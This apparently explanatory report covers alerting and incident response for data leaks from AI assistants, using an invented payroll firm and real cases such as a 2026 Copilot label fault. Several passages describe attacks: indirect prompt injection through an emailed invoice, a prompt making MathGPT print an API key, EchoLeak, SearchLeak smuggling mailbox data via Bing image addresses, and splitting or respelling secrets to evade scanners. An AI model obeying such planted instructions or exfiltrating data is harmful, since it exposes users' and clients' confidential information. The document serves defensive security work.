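# Alerts and incident response for data leaks from AI assistants

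## How AI assistants leak data and how organisations respond

An AI assistant is a product built on a language model, a program that generates text in reply to text. Assistants answer questions from employees or customers, and many can also read a user's files and email, search the web, or use other software, for instance to send a message. A data leak happens when an attack, an error or misuse lets data reach a person, system or place that should not have it. To catch leaks, organisations log what their assistants do and run detection rules over the logs. A team called the security operations centre (SOC) reviews what the rules flag and starts the response.

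Ordinary software usually leaks data because someone exploits a flaw in the code or sets a permission wrongly. AI assistants can leak data in both of these ways, but the text they read can also change what they do. The *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free security guidance, points out that an attacker can therefore extract information through the wording of an input, without exploiting a flaw in the code. An assistant can also go wrong without an attacker, because a language model's output varies from run to run.

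### One request, from prompt to stored history

Tarn Payroll, an invented company, pays wages for 240 client firms. Each client is a tenant, a customer organisation on a shared service whose data must stay separate from other customers' data. Tarn's assistant serves its own support staff and the clients' payroll clerks, and handles about 10,000 requests a day. It can read support tickets, client folders and staff email, search the web, send email and create sharing links. The language model behind it runs on an outside provider's servers. Tarn has a security operations centre (SOC) with five analysts.

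Priya, a support agent at Tarn, asks the assistant why the March pay run failed for Corbel Foods, one of the tenants. Her question is the prompt, and data can leak as soon as she sends it. If she pastes in a bank file or a password to help the assistant, that data goes to the model provider's servers before the assistant answers.

In the next step, retrieval, the assistant's software searches the folders that Priya has permission to open, picks passages that look relevant and adds them to the prompt. If someone has filed another client's salaries in the Corbel folder, it adds those too. A passage may also contain instructions that an outsider planted, such as a line in an emailed invoice telling the assistant to look up passwords. Security people call this indirect prompt injection.

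The model then generates either an answer or a tool call, which is a structured request that the assistant's software carries out, such as to query a database, search the web or send an email. Tool calls can directly cause egress, the movement of data out of the organisation's systems to an outside address, even when nobody intends it. If the assistant searches the web for an error message together with Corbel's account number, the number ends up in a search company's logs. OWASP describes a worse case involving MathGPT, a prototype that solved maths problems by writing and running code. A malicious prompt led it to print the secret settings of its host environment, including an API key, which is in effect a password that one program uses with another.

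The reply goes back to Priya and may include information she should not see. The assistant keeps a copy of the conversation after the request is finished. A colleague may open that copy later, a memory feature may reuse it in another answer, and the provider may train on it if the contract allows.

What can Tarn see of all this afterwards? The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project under the standards body OASIS, lists twelve attributes worth logging in CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025). Some of them, such as response time and statistical drift, have more to do with overload or tampering. For leaks the useful ones are these:

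- **Identity**: the person or machine account behind each action. At Tarn this is Priya's login, or the service account that ran a query for her.
- **Prompt text and completion text**: what went into the model and what came out. A password in either one shows up here.
- **Retrieved documents**: which files the assistant fetched, and so whether another client's salaries were among them.
- **Tool calls**: every outside or internal tool the assistant invoked. CoSAI also wants the arguments inspected, and without those a log shows that a web search took place but not that it contained an account number.
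- **Session and trace identifiers**: the keys that join the other records. A session identifier ties together the turns of one conversation, and a trace identifier follows one request across several services.

An assistant may answer the same prompt differently each time, so an investigator can't reliably see what a user saw by running the prompt again, as they could by reopening a file on an ordinary file server. CoSAI therefore asks organisations to preserve the raw output, but the log then becomes a second store of sensitive data. At 10,000 requests a day, Tarn's log would fill up with salaries and bank details, and carelessly granting permission to search it would cause a worse leak than most of those it is meant to help detect. CoSAI recommends privacy controls on prompt logs. It also acknowledges that storage is finite, so organisations need to set a retention period when they design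 the system.

These fields also record only what happens inside the assistant. If Priya copies the reply into her private email, the assistant's log won't show it. Data loss prevention (DLP) software, which finds sensitive data in files, messages or model output and warns about it or blocks it, may detect the copying.

### Events, alerts, cases and incidents

Tarn sends all its logs to a SIEM, a system that collects logs from many sources, runs detection rules on them and lets analysts search them. Each log line records an event, such as the assistant opening a file for Priya at 10:42. An alert is a notice, generated by a rule, that an event needs attention. For example, Tarn might have a rule that generates an alert whenever a retrieved file belongs to a different tenant from the ticket under discussion. A case is a set of alerts that analysts handle together, such as three of these alerts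 from one conversation. An incident is a case that someone has judged to involve real harm or an imminent threat of it.

If each request produces six log lines, Tarn records 60,000 events a day. Its rules might turn those events into 40 alerts, which its analysts might group into 25 cases. Most days would have no incident.

The last step, declaring an incident, is a human judgement. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the standard American reference, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as Special Publication 800-61, revision 3. It takes its definition of an incident from a US statute, which covers anything that actually or imminently jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information without lawful authority, or that violates or imminently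 threatens to violate the law or security policy. Because policy violations count, an incident need not cause harm. Organisations then set their own criteria for declaring an incident, so two SOCs with identical logs can honestly report different numbers of incidents.

A vulnerability is a weakness through which data could escape. It differs from a leak or a policy breach, though people often use the three terms interchangeably. EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers at Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, was a grave vulnerability with no known leak. A specially worded email could make the assistant send out sensitive data without the recipient clicking on anything, and the flaw received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. According to OWASP, no customer was compromised before Microsoft patched it.

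A policy breach is a broken rule, whether or not any data leaks. Suppose Tarn promises to delete chat histories after 30 days, but the deletion job fails and the histories stay in the same store, behind the same permissions, for 60 days. Tarn has broken its policy without leaking anything. A leak can also happen without a policy breach. Suppose an administrator opens a salary folder to all staff by mistake, and the assistant quotes from it to someone in marketing. Every permission check passed and perhaps no written rule was broken, yet the data reached a person who should not have it. "Should" in the definition of a leak therefore has to refer to what the data's owner intended, because if it referred only to what the system permitted, a wrong permission could never cause a leak.

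### A hard case: the Copilot fault of January 2026

Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat is an assistant that works across a company's email and documents. Administrators can write a DLP rule to stop Copilot from processing anything with a given sensitivity label, such as "Confidential". Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test in which the rule worked as designed after the code error was fixed. The author sent a labelled email about a fictitious Project Bunny and then asked Copilot about it. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content.

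For some weeks, a code error caused Copilot to summarise labelled emails in Sent Items and Drafts despite that protection. Customers reported the problem on 21 January 2026. Microsoft published advisory CW1226324 on 3 February, and its update of 10 February, 20 days after the first reports, described a fix that was still rolling out. Office365ITPros did not know whether the error had always existed or had come in with a later change. Without a start date, nobody can calculate the exposure time, which runs from the start of a leak to its containment.

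Microsoft told ITPro (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*) that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see" and that its access controls had stayed intact. Copilot had summarised emails for the same user who wrote them. A notice about the fault also appeared on an NHS England support dashboard. The health service said that the emails remained accessible only to the people who wrote them and that no patient data had been exposed, according to BBC reporting relayed in *Microsoft Copilot Chat exposes confidential emails of users* (Shrivastava, 2026). Both organisations have a stake in whether data leaked, but their statements fit the mechanism that the advisory describes.

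TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* calls Microsoft's statement technically true but beside the point. It argues that the user's clearance was never in doubt, and that the AI processed content the rule was meant to keep away from it. Office365ITPros holds that "a policy is a policy" even for drafts, though it grants that they matter less because they haven't been shared with anyone.

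The disagreement is about whether only people count as recipients, in which case nothing leaked, or whether systems count too. There is a practical reason to count systems. For example, Tarn's finance director might draft a list of redundancies, label it Confidential, and later ask an assistant with this fault about staffing. Only she sees the summary, but it may stay in her chat history without the label, and she may paste it into a document that other staff can open. Keeping the assistant away from the original was meant to prevent that.

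The Copilot fault looks like a leak to a system, caused by a vulnerability in Microsoft's code and in breach of the customer's policy. Whether it was an incident again depends on the definition. NIST's clause on policy violations seems to cover it. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026), an entry in an international monitor of AI harms, labels it an "AI Incident", but that label carries little weight because an AI generated the reasoning and the OECD does not present it as its official view. A SOC that reserves the word "incident" for real or imminent harm should have opened a case and checked where the summaries went. In most organisations, it could probably then have closed the case without declaring an incident.

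### The response cycle

The 2012 edition of NIST's guide described incident response as a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review afterwards. Nelson and colleagues say they replaced this model because incidents are now frequent and recovery often takes weeks or months, so organisations need to apply lessons before recovery is complete. Incidents used to be rare and narrow, and a separate team could usually resolve one in a day or two.

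Their revision uses six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect are continuous and make up the preparation. At Tarn they would include deciding who may switch the assistant off, keeping a list of every folder and tool it can reach, and limiting those to what the work needs. Detect, Respond and Recover make up the response. Tarn's analysts find the cross-tenant retrieval and declare an incident if it meets the criteria. They then contain it by stopping it from continuing or spreading, for example by cutting the assistant off from the client folders. Eradication removes the cause, here the misfiled salaries or the wrong permission. Recovery restores the connection once someone has checked that it is safe. Improvement takes place during all six functions, and a lesson learnt during detection can lead to a rule change the same afternoon.

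NIST leaves the technical detail to others, saying it changes too fast for a single static document. CoSAI provides some of that detail for AI, along with sample playbooks (written or automated sequences of response steps). Its containment advice depends on how the assistant is built. If the assistant has memory, responders reset the memory and purge the conversation history. If it retrieves documents, they quarantine the data source, and if it acts through tools, they disable the tools. Some of these measures destroy evidence. Purging the history stops planted instructions from working again but also deletes the record of what the assistant was told, so CoSAI advises making forensic copies before containment begins. Copying during a live leak prolongs the exposure, so teams benefit from automating it beforehand.

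OWASP wrote its guide for security staff without deep knowledge of generative AI, to complement existing procedures. It defines an AI incident very broadly, as any event where an AI system's behaviour leads to unintended, harmful or risk-elevating outcomes. That would include an airline chatbot inventing a refund policy, which is a real problem but not one for analysts who investigate leaks. The guide's advice to treat prompts as evidence is more useful to them. Investigators of a conventional break-in look for suspicious files and network addresses, but the trace of an attack on an assistant may be a sentence in an uploaded document, so analysts have to examine the wording. OWASP also warns that even developers may be unable to explain why a model produced a particular output, so some investigations will end with a working fix but no confirmed cause.

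### Provider and customer

Few organisations control every part of the assistant they run. CoSAI assigns model robustness, server security and a standard set of safeguards to providers (the developers of models and agents, and the companies that host them). It assigns customers responsibility for what goes into the prompt, filtering within the application, compliance and incident detection.

The Copilot fault shows a weakness in such a division of responsibility. Customers had done their part by labelling the emails and writing the rule, and they also noticed the failure, but only Microsoft could repair the defect in its code. Until it did, customers could only turn the feature off. Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told the BBC that organisations would normally do that and wait, but that hype about AI makes this nearly impossible, according to GMX's *Microsoft acknowledges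 its AI-powered workplace assistant mistakenly accessed and summarised confidential emails*.

Nelson and colleagues advise stating in the contract who is responsible for what, including whether the provider may immediately shut down a service on the customer's behalf. They see an advantage in using a provider, since it can compare events across all its customers and may spot an attack before any of them does. But it also has privileged access to their systems, so a compromised provider puts all of them at risk.

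Tarn is both a customer of the company that hosts its language model and a provider to 240 clients. If a payroll clerk at Corbel sees another firm's salaries in a reply, Corbel can do little more than report it. The model's host may hold a copy of the prompt and the answer, but only Tarn has the record of which file the assistant retrieved and whose folder it came from.

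## Alerts on secrets and personal data in an assistant's output

Tarn can also scan the text of each reply for secrets and personal data. Suppose the assistant answers Priya's question about the failed pay run by quoting an engineer's note, and the note contains a GitHub token, a company card number, and the name and home address of a Corbel employee. (A GitHub token is a string that lets a program log in to GitHub, a site where developers store code.) No single method reliably finds all of these, so scanners usually combine several.

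### How software scans a reply

The simplest method is a fixed pattern, written as a regular expression, that specifies which characters a string may contain and in what order. Patterns work best when the company that issues a key makes it easy to recognise. GitHub's old tokens were 40-character strings that looked exactly like the hashes programmers use to label versions of code. In *Behind GitHub's new authentication token formats*, GitHub explains that it gave each kind of token a prefix, such as "ghp_" for a personal access token. Because the underscore isn't a Base64 character, random-looking strings in that common encoding can't contain the prefix by accident. GitHub expected the prefix alone to cut the false-positive rate of its secret scanning to 0.5%.

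Patterns go out of date when formats change. GitHub (2026) announced that tokens that start with "ghs_" would grow from 40 characters to about 520. A pattern for exactly 36 letters and digits after the prefix won't match the new tokens, because they also contain dots and extra underscores. GitHub later recommended a pattern with a minimum length and no maximum.

A pattern can also fail because of the text around a key. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, Mishra (2026) generated credentials from the rules of Mishra's own open-source scanner and placed them in twelve kinds of context, such as a quoted setting or a web address. In ten of these, the right rule matched at least 99.7% of the time. When the credential ended in a hyphen, it matched only 52% of the time. The faulty rules required a word boundary after the key, but regular expressions don't count a hyphen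 as part of a word, so there is no boundary between a hyphen and a quotation mark. About one in 64 keys for SendGrid, an email-sending service, should end in a hyphen, and the scanner missed every such key in the test.

Mishra found a different fault in Gitleaks, a widely used scanner. For six of the nine key types it detected, Gitleaks recognised a key only if the next character was on a short list, which left out the comma, the closing bracket and the ampersand. It would therefore miss a key of these six types if an assistant put it in the middle of a web address, followed by an ampersand.

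A checksum helps to weed out strings that merely look right. It is a digit or a few characters that the issuer calculates from the rest of the string. Card numbers use the Luhn check. Starting from the right, double every second digit, subtract 9 from any result above 9, and add everything up. The number passes if the total is a multiple of 10. Here is the check on 4012 8888 8888 1881, a number that payment companies publish for testing:

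| | | | | | | | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Value to add | 8 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 7 | 1 |

The total is 90, so the number passes. If the last digit were 2, the total would be 91 and the number would fail. For any first fifteen digits, exactly one final digit makes the number pass, so the check rejects nine in ten random sixteen-digit numbers.

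A number that passes the Luhn check may be an order number rather than a card number. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, give the example of 4111 1111 1111 1111, which passes the check but which a detector should ignore because it is labelled as an order number in the sentence. (PII stands for personally identifiable information.) They also advise against running the check too early, because a partly masked card number fails it, yet an organisation may still want to know about that number.

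GitHub's 32-bit checksum is much stronger. It has about 4.3 billion possible values, so accidental matches almost never happen. But anyone can calculate a correct checksum for a fake token, as the Apache Software Foundation's *Draft ASF token standard FAQ* notes. The FAQ adds that the cryptographic methods that would stop deliberate fakes have significant drawbacks.

To catch keys in formats that nobody has written a pattern for, scanners look for strings that seem random, as measured by Shannon entropy. If *p* is the share of the string that each distinct character makes up, the entropy per character is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*. A string of 32 different characters scores 5 bits, "summer2026" scores about 2.9, and a row of identical letters scores 0. The scanner flags long strings that score above a chosen threshold, so it will miss "summer2026" even if that is the administrator's password, and it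 will flag many harmless hashes. In Mishra's tests, an entropy check caught some of the hyphenated keys that the patterns missed, but it reported them as medium severity when they should have been high or critical. It missed the SendGrid keys because they contain a dot, which was not in its list of allowed characters.

Names and addresses have no prefix or checksum and aren't random, so scanners find them with a trained recogniser, a machine-learning model that labels pieces of text according to the words around them. OpenAI's Privacy Filter is a small model of this kind with eight categories, including people, addresses and secrets. In *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) measured how much it depends on hints. On synthetic sentences, it found 92% of phone numbers when earlier words in the sentence identified the number as a phone number,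 and 32% when the number stood alone. For addresses, the figures were 41% and 21%.

Exact matching can check whether something that looks like a bank account number belongs to one of Tarn's clients, which a recogniser cannot do. Microsoft's *Learn about exact data match based sensitive information types* describes how it works. The organisation takes a table of real records, adds a random value called a salt, and turns each value into a hash, a fixed-length string from which nobody can directly calculate the original. It uploads only the hashes, and the scanner hashes candidate strings in the same way and looks them up. The table can hold 100 million rows and be refreshed daily. Tarn could load everyone on its clients' payrolls, but would miss anyone added since the last refresh. Exact matching also shares some of the weaknesses of patterns, because a pattern must first pick out the main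 value. A surname or date of birth nearby then raises the confidence of the match.

The last method, which applies only to credentials, is to check with the company that issued a key whether it still works. GitHub's *Secret scanning supports on-demand token validity checks* (2023) describes a button that sends the secret to the provider and updates the alert with the result. In July 2025, GitHub extended such checks to more than 40 further types of secret. The check shows whether an attacker could currently use the key, but it cannot test a password for an internal system that no outside provider knows about.

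A careless live check could send a working key to the wrong company, because prefixes are not unique. Semgrep, which sells scanning software, notes in *Secrets Story* that DeepSeek keys and older OpenAI keys both start with "sk-" and look similar. An alert may also still matter when the check finds that a key no longer works. If the engineer had already revoked the token in Priya's reply, nobody could use it, but the assistant could still open a note where engineers keep tokens.

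### What evaluations have found

*IssueGuard* (Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested secret scanners on software issue reports, which mix prose with pasted logs and code and so resemble a support assistant's replies more than source code does. Precision is the share of alerts that flag real secrets, and recall is the share of real secrets that raise an alert.

| Detector | Test text | Precision | Recall |
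|---|---|---|---|
| 761 patterns alone | Issue reports | 7% | 100% |
| Gitleaks | Issue reports | 49% | 90% |
| TruffleHog | Issue reports | 55% | 94% |
| Patterns plus a trained classifier | Issue reports | 92% | 93% |
| Patterns plus a trained classifier | 178 real repositories | 51% | 87% |

The 100% is less impressive than it looks because Rahman and colleagues built the test set by running 761 patterns over the reports and labelling the matches, so it could not include a secret that no pattern matched. The drop in the last row matters more for anyone choosing a tool. The researchers' own classifier lost nearly half its precision when it moved from their test set to real projects.

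Recall can be much lower on secrets found by other means. In *Secrets That Survive Everything*, Gorijala (2026) used a language model and manual review to collect 194 credentials from the code that one company's web applications sent to browsers. The best scanner that only read the code found 36.6% of them, the best scanner of any kind found 77.8%, and 27 credentials went undetected by all nine scanners. Gorijala declares a conflict of interest as a developer of one of the tools, and the company relied heavily on a single cloud provider. Some of the credentials were encrypted until the application ran, which will rarely be true of credentials in a chatbot's reply. Even so, the result is a reason to distrust recall figures from test sets built with patterns.

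The results for personal data vary even more. Presidio is an open-source detector that relies largely on rules. In *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026), two versions of it found 75% and 78% of the personal data in tutoring sessions, but about three in four of the items they flagged were ordinary text, because the numbers in maths problems look like identifiers. Presidio's recall was 13% and its precision 15% on *PIIBench* (2026), which merges ten datasets and counts a detection only if its type and exact boundaries are right. *REDACT* (2026) sorted personal data by sensitivity. Presidio found 7% of the most sensitive items, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

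So the same software found between 7% and 78% of its targets, depending on the text and on what the testers counted. Hsu and Berlin isolated the effect of what testers count by scoring the same predictions on the same text against two sets of labels. On a dataset in eight languages, their detector found 92% of social security numbers under their own labels and 24% under the original ones. The original labels often marked a number as a social security number when nothing in the sentence suggested that it was one. Whether a detector should flag such numbers is a policy question that each organisation has to settle before it can meaningfully measure recall on its own assistant's replies.

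Training on local examples helps a lot. Privacy Filter had a precision of 41% and a recall of 80% on a set of legal and medical questions. Training it on a tenth of the available examples raised both to 96%. Rules may still be good enough for structured identifiers such as card numbers. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) describes a pipeline that uses rules for these and a trained model for the rest.

### Why most alerts are false

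A hypothetical service sends 1,000,000 replies a day, of which 20 contain a real leak. Its scanner has a recall of 95% and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless replies, so each day it catches 19 of the 20 leaks and flags about 1,000 harmless replies. Its precision is 19 out of about 1,019, or just under 2%.

This scanner's precision is low because leaks are rare, not because the scanner is faulty. On a test set with equal numbers of secrets and harmless strings, its precision would be 99.9%. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) used such a set, with 1,500 of each. Balanced sets are reasonable for comparing models, but their precision figures don't apply to live traffic.

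An overall false-alarm rate of 0.1% is also harder to reach than it sounds. Hsu and Berlin tuned each detector to wrongly flag at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations, but they applied the limit separately to each category of data. Their own detector has 12 categories, so if the false alarms never overlapped, the total could reach 1.2%, or 12,000 a day for the invented service.

A live-key check that removes 98% of the false alerts would leave about 20 of them beside the 19 real ones, raising precision to 19 out of 39, or about 49%. This assumes that every alert concerns a key and that all 19 leaked keys still work. If 5 of the 19 real alerts and 400 of the 1,000 false ones concern home addresses instead, the check can't remove any of those, because no provider can confirm whether an address is "live". It would cut the other 600 false alerts to 12, leaving 412 false alerts and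 a precision of about 4%. A team that discarded every unconfirmed alert to shorten its queue would miss all five leaked addresses.

Tarn handles only 10,000 requests a day, so at the same rates it would get about ten false alarms a day and one real leak every five days. Its analysts could read that many. But if it checked for 12 categories and their false alarms didn't overlap, the analysts would get 120 false alarms a day, three times the total number of alerts its rules produce now.

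False alarms often recur, which makes them easier to reduce. *Argus* (2025) found that a few rules produced most of TruffleHog's false positives. When Mishra ran the open-source scanner over 292,527 lines of real code, all ten of its findings were false. Six of them flagged the same documentation template, so one narrow exception would have removed those six.

### Hard examples

A language model asked to write sample code may make up a key with the right prefix and length, so that it matches the pattern and has high entropy. If the format has a checksum, the invented key will almost certainly fail it, since the model would have to calculate the right value. If there is no checksum, the live check may help. According to GitHub's *Remediation made simple* (2023), its check for GitHub's own tokens can sometimes show whether a token was ever active. If the issuer can't tell whether a key was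 ever active, an invented key and a revoked one look the same. An analyst can then search the prompt and the retrieved documents for the string. If it is in neither, the model probably made it up, though it could also have memorised a stranger's key during training.

*A sample from documentation.* The template in Mishra's study was a database address with placeholders for the username and password, and the scanner rated it critical. Three other false findings were passwords in example tests. Nothing has leaked in such cases, because the owner meant the text to be public. De Bourcy and colleagues trained Privacy Filter to ignore sample credentials but still list them among its likely false alarms. Tarn could keep a list of exact strings to ignore, such as the test card number above. Ignoring any string near the word "example" would be riskier, because engineers paste real keys into examples.

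*A user's own address.* A payroll clerk at Corbel asks which home address Tarn holds for her, and the assistant tells her. The recogniser correctly labels the address, but an alert would be false because the address is her own. Better recognisers won't fix this, because Tarn has to compare the person in the record with the login behind the request. Exact matching makes that possible if the table links each address to an employee. *PII-Bench* (2025) tests the related skill of telling which personal details a question needs.

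*A secret in another form.* Someone can ask the assistant to put spaces between the characters of a key or to spell out the digits. When De Bourcy and colleagues tested such variants on Privacy Filter, its recall was 63% for unusual spacing and 67% for digits written as words. With phonetic spelling ("charlie oscar"), only 27% of what it flagged was correct, partly because the words look like names. Recall also falls in other languages: when a hint came before the personal data, the filter found 96% of it in English and 72% in Turkish. Paraphrase is even harder to detect. If the assistant tells an employee that the finance director earns slightly more than twice what the employee does, it has disclosed a salary without printing a number. No method that looks for strings will find that, so it is better to check the list of retrieved documents.

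*A secret in pieces.* A user could also get a 40-character key out of the assistant ten characters at a time, over four replies, none of which matches the pattern. Tarn can use the session identifier to join the replies and scan them together, although extra words between the pieces may stop the joined text from matching. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, instead kept a running estimate of how much secret information a conversation had given away. This method detected attacks that reply-by-reply checks missed, but they tested it on a small set of their own and call the results preliminary.

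Assistants usually display text while the model is still generating it, so if the scan runs at the end, Priya may have copied the token by the time the alert arrives. Scanning text before displaying it delays the reply because the software has to wait for enough text to scan. The scan itself takes little time. Hsu and Berlin measured a median of 20 milliseconds for their detector and 174 for Privacy Filter. At 400 characters a second, holding back the latest 40 characters delays the display by a tenth of a second, but holding back enough for one of GitHub's 520-character tokens delays it by 1.3 seconds. Software can avoid most of that delay by pausing only when a known prefix appears.

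Recognisers are harder to use on a stream, because the words that explain a value may come after it. Privacy Filter found 86% of personal data when those words came first, 71% when they came afterwards and 58% when there were none. A scanner that must decide before it sees the later words will probably do about as well as it does with none. Chauhan and Revankar tried reading signals inside the model before it produced any text. That requires access to the model's internals, which Tarn does not have because an outside provider runs the model.

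### Blocking, masking and alerting

When a scanner flags a reply, the software can block the whole reply, mask the matched string, or deliver the reply unchanged and alert the analysts. In the invented service, blocking would stop 19 leaks a day but also withhold about 1,000 harmless replies. Masking would stop the same leaks and leave the harmless replies readable, with a gap in each. Sometimes the gap hides the part the user needed. For example, a tutoring assistant that masks every long number would hide the answers to some arithmetic problems. Alerts alone withhold no replies, but all 19 leaks reach a reader before the analysts find out.

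The right choice depends on the detector. Tarn should automatically mask a GitHub token with a valid prefix and checksum, because such a match is almost never false and users rarely need to see a token in a chat. At a payroll company, many replies are supposed to contain names and addresses, so masking them all would make the assistant useless. It makes more sense to deliver those replies and alert only when the person in the record has nothing to do with the request.

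Choosing the action by category can also fail when a detector finds sensitive data but mislabels it. Hsu and Berlin show a German sentence containing a card number that one detector labelled as a tax number and another as a phone number. If Tarn masked card numbers and tax numbers but only logged phone numbers, the second detector's mistake would let the card number through.

Successfully masked data should still trigger an alert, though a less urgent one than an unmasked leak. The token remains in the engineer's note, and the next user may get it with spaces between the characters, which the mask could miss. When a response is blocked, a neutral refusal reveals less than one that describes what was found. In the Office365ITPros test, Copilot told the user that it had found an internal reference it could not disclose, which confirmed that the reference existed.

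### The copy inside the alert

Suppose the scanner detects the token in Priya's reply and sends an alert that quotes it. The token is now in the SIEM as well as in the note. If the SIEM emails the alert to the five analysts and opens a ticket, it creates more copies, some of which may be in places with weaker permissions than the original.

Microsoft (2024) announced a feature for investigating risky use of AI that shows analysts the prompt, the response and the sensitive information in a single view. It replaces users' names with pseudonyms by default, restricts access by role and keeps audit logs. These limits are sensible, but replacing the user's name doesn't hide personal data in the response, such as a salary.

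Copies of a secret in logs can also get back into an assistant's input. Chen, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, examined 17,022 add-ons for AI agents and attributed 73.5% of the flaws that leaked credentials to debug logging. Agent software gives the model whatever a program prints, so a key printed for debugging becomes part of the model's input. Tarn's assistant reads support tickets, so if an analyst pastes the leaked token into one, the assistant may quote it to somebody else.

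The simplest protection is to mask the value in the alert and keep only its type, its prefix and perhaps the last four characters. Nobody could guess the rest of a long random token, but this partial masking works badly for short values. An eight-digit bank account number with four digits showing has only 10,000 possibilities, so the alert should show none of its digits.

An alert can also include a hash of the value. The same token always gives the same hash, so analysts can see that ten alerts concern one token without storing the token. But an ordinary computer can hash all 100 million eight-digit numbers in minutes and find the one that matches. For short values, Tarn needs a keyed hash, which nobody can calculate without a secret key, and it should keep that key outside the SIEM.

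Analysts will sometimes need the original text, such as when they have to judge whether a number was an account number. The alert can include the trace identifier, which they can use to find the reply in the restricted prompt log, where Tarn already keeps a copy and can record who opens it. The live check should run before the masking because no provider can check a token from its last four characters. But those four characters and the provider's name are usually enough for the engineer to identify the token to revoke.

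## Alerts on external traffic, bulk sharing and sharing between tenants

Tarn can raise some alerts without relying on software to recognise the data. A text scanner will miss a salary that the assistant paraphrases, but if the assistant sends the paraphrase to a web server that nobody at Tarn has heard of, the destination alone is reason for an alert. Tarn can also raise alerts when an account reads or shares far more than usual, or when one client's data reaches another client.

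### How data gets out

Tarn's assistant can send data out by email. It can also send data out as a side effect of displaying a reply or saving a file, and these routes are easier to overlook.

| Channel | How data leaves | Where a trace remains |
|---|---|---|
| Image in a reply | The user's browser requests the image when it displays the reply, and the image's address can contain data | The reply text; the web proxy's log |
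| Link in a reply | The user clicks on an address that contains data | The reply text; the web proxy's log |
| Web search | The search company receives the query | The arguments of the tool call |
| Other tool calls | An outside service receives text or files | The arguments of the tool call; the service's own log |
| Email | The recipient receives text and attachments | The mail server's log |
| Saved file | Software that previews or checks the file opens a link in it | The record of the file's creation; the storage provider's network log |
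| Code sandbox | A program that the assistant wrote contacts an outside server | The code in the tool call; the sandbox's network log |

A web proxy is a server through which a company's computers reach the web. A sandbox is an isolated environment in which an assistant can run code.

Images in replies are awkward to monitor because the reader's browser contacts the outside address, and the assistant's server never does. When Priya reads a reply with an image in it, the request from her laptop is one of thousands her browser makes every day. Tarn has to match the address in the reply with the address in the proxy log to see that the assistant caused the request. If a payroll clerk at Corbel reads the reply, the request leaves from Corbel's network, so Tarn can check only the reply text.

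### What makes a request suspicious

Tarn can list the domains that its assistant has contacted in the past 30 days and raise an alert for any other. The usefulness of this rule depends on the channel. Images in Tarn's replies come from its own site and perhaps two others, so a new image host is rare and worth investigating. Web searches, however, often lead to new sites. If the assistant opens pages on 400 sites a day and 5% of them are new, the rule will add 20 alerts a day to the 40 that Tarn already gets. New behaviour is common in other logs too. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) reports that detectors that flagged new behaviour raised 32,000 signals a day on real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory.

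The length of a web address is another signal. An address can hold thousands of characters, enough for a whole email, while the address of an ordinary image might have 100. A limit of 300 characters would catch the email but not a six-digit security code. Addresses that contain encoded text also tend to look random, so the entropy score used to find passwords will flag them, but it will also flag the tracking codes in many ordinary links.

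A more specific test is to decode the address and search it for text that the assistant retrieved in the same conversation. If the assistant has just read a six-digit security code in an email and the same digits appear in an image address, the address's length and randomness hardly matter. The test fails if the assistant encrypts the code or describes it in other words.

Tarn can also look at the order of events. Willison (2025) uses the phrase "lethal trifecta" for a system that has access to private data, reads text from people who may be malicious, and can send data out. Tarn's assistant has all three by design, so an alert on that combination would never clear. Tarn can, however, monitor whether a single conversation uses all three. Suppose the assistant reads an emailed invoice from an outside sender at 10:42:03, opens Corbel's salary folder two seconds later, and at 10:42:09 includes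 an image from an unfamiliar site in its reply. Priya deals with invoices and salaries all day, so neither of the first two steps is odd on its own, but followed by the image they look like a theft in progress. The assistant can read the invoice and the salaries in either order, since both texts are in the model's context when it writes the reply.

This rule still needs narrowing. If 30% of Tarn's 10,000 daily requests involve text from outside, 40% involve private data and 5% lead to an outside request, and if these conditions are independent, 60 requests a day will meet all three. Requiring a destination that is new for its channel might leave one in 20 of those, or three a day. The conditions probably aren't independent, because support agents handle outside text and client data together. Tarn would have to measure the overlap on its own traffic.

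If the assistant has a memory, the rule also has to apply across conversations. An instruction planted in an invoice on Monday could stay in memory until Thursday, when the assistant opens a salary folder in a new chat. Tarn would need to mark the stored text as external and count it as untrusted whenever the assistant uses it again.

### Why an approved domain is not enough

An organisation can allow traffic only to approved destinations instead of looking for suspicious ones. A web page can do this for images with a Content Security Policy, which lists the domains the browser may load them from. Microsoft 365 Copilot had such a list, and researchers got data past it twice in 2026.

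Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a flaw in Copilot's enterprise search, which searches a company's emails, meetings and files. The victim clicked on a link to a genuine Microsoft address. Text in the link made Copilot search the victim's mailbox and put what it found into the address of an image. The list of addresses the browser was allowed to contact included all of Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which has a feature that fetches images from addresses users supply. The browser therefore sent the data to Bing, which passed it to a server the researchers controlled.

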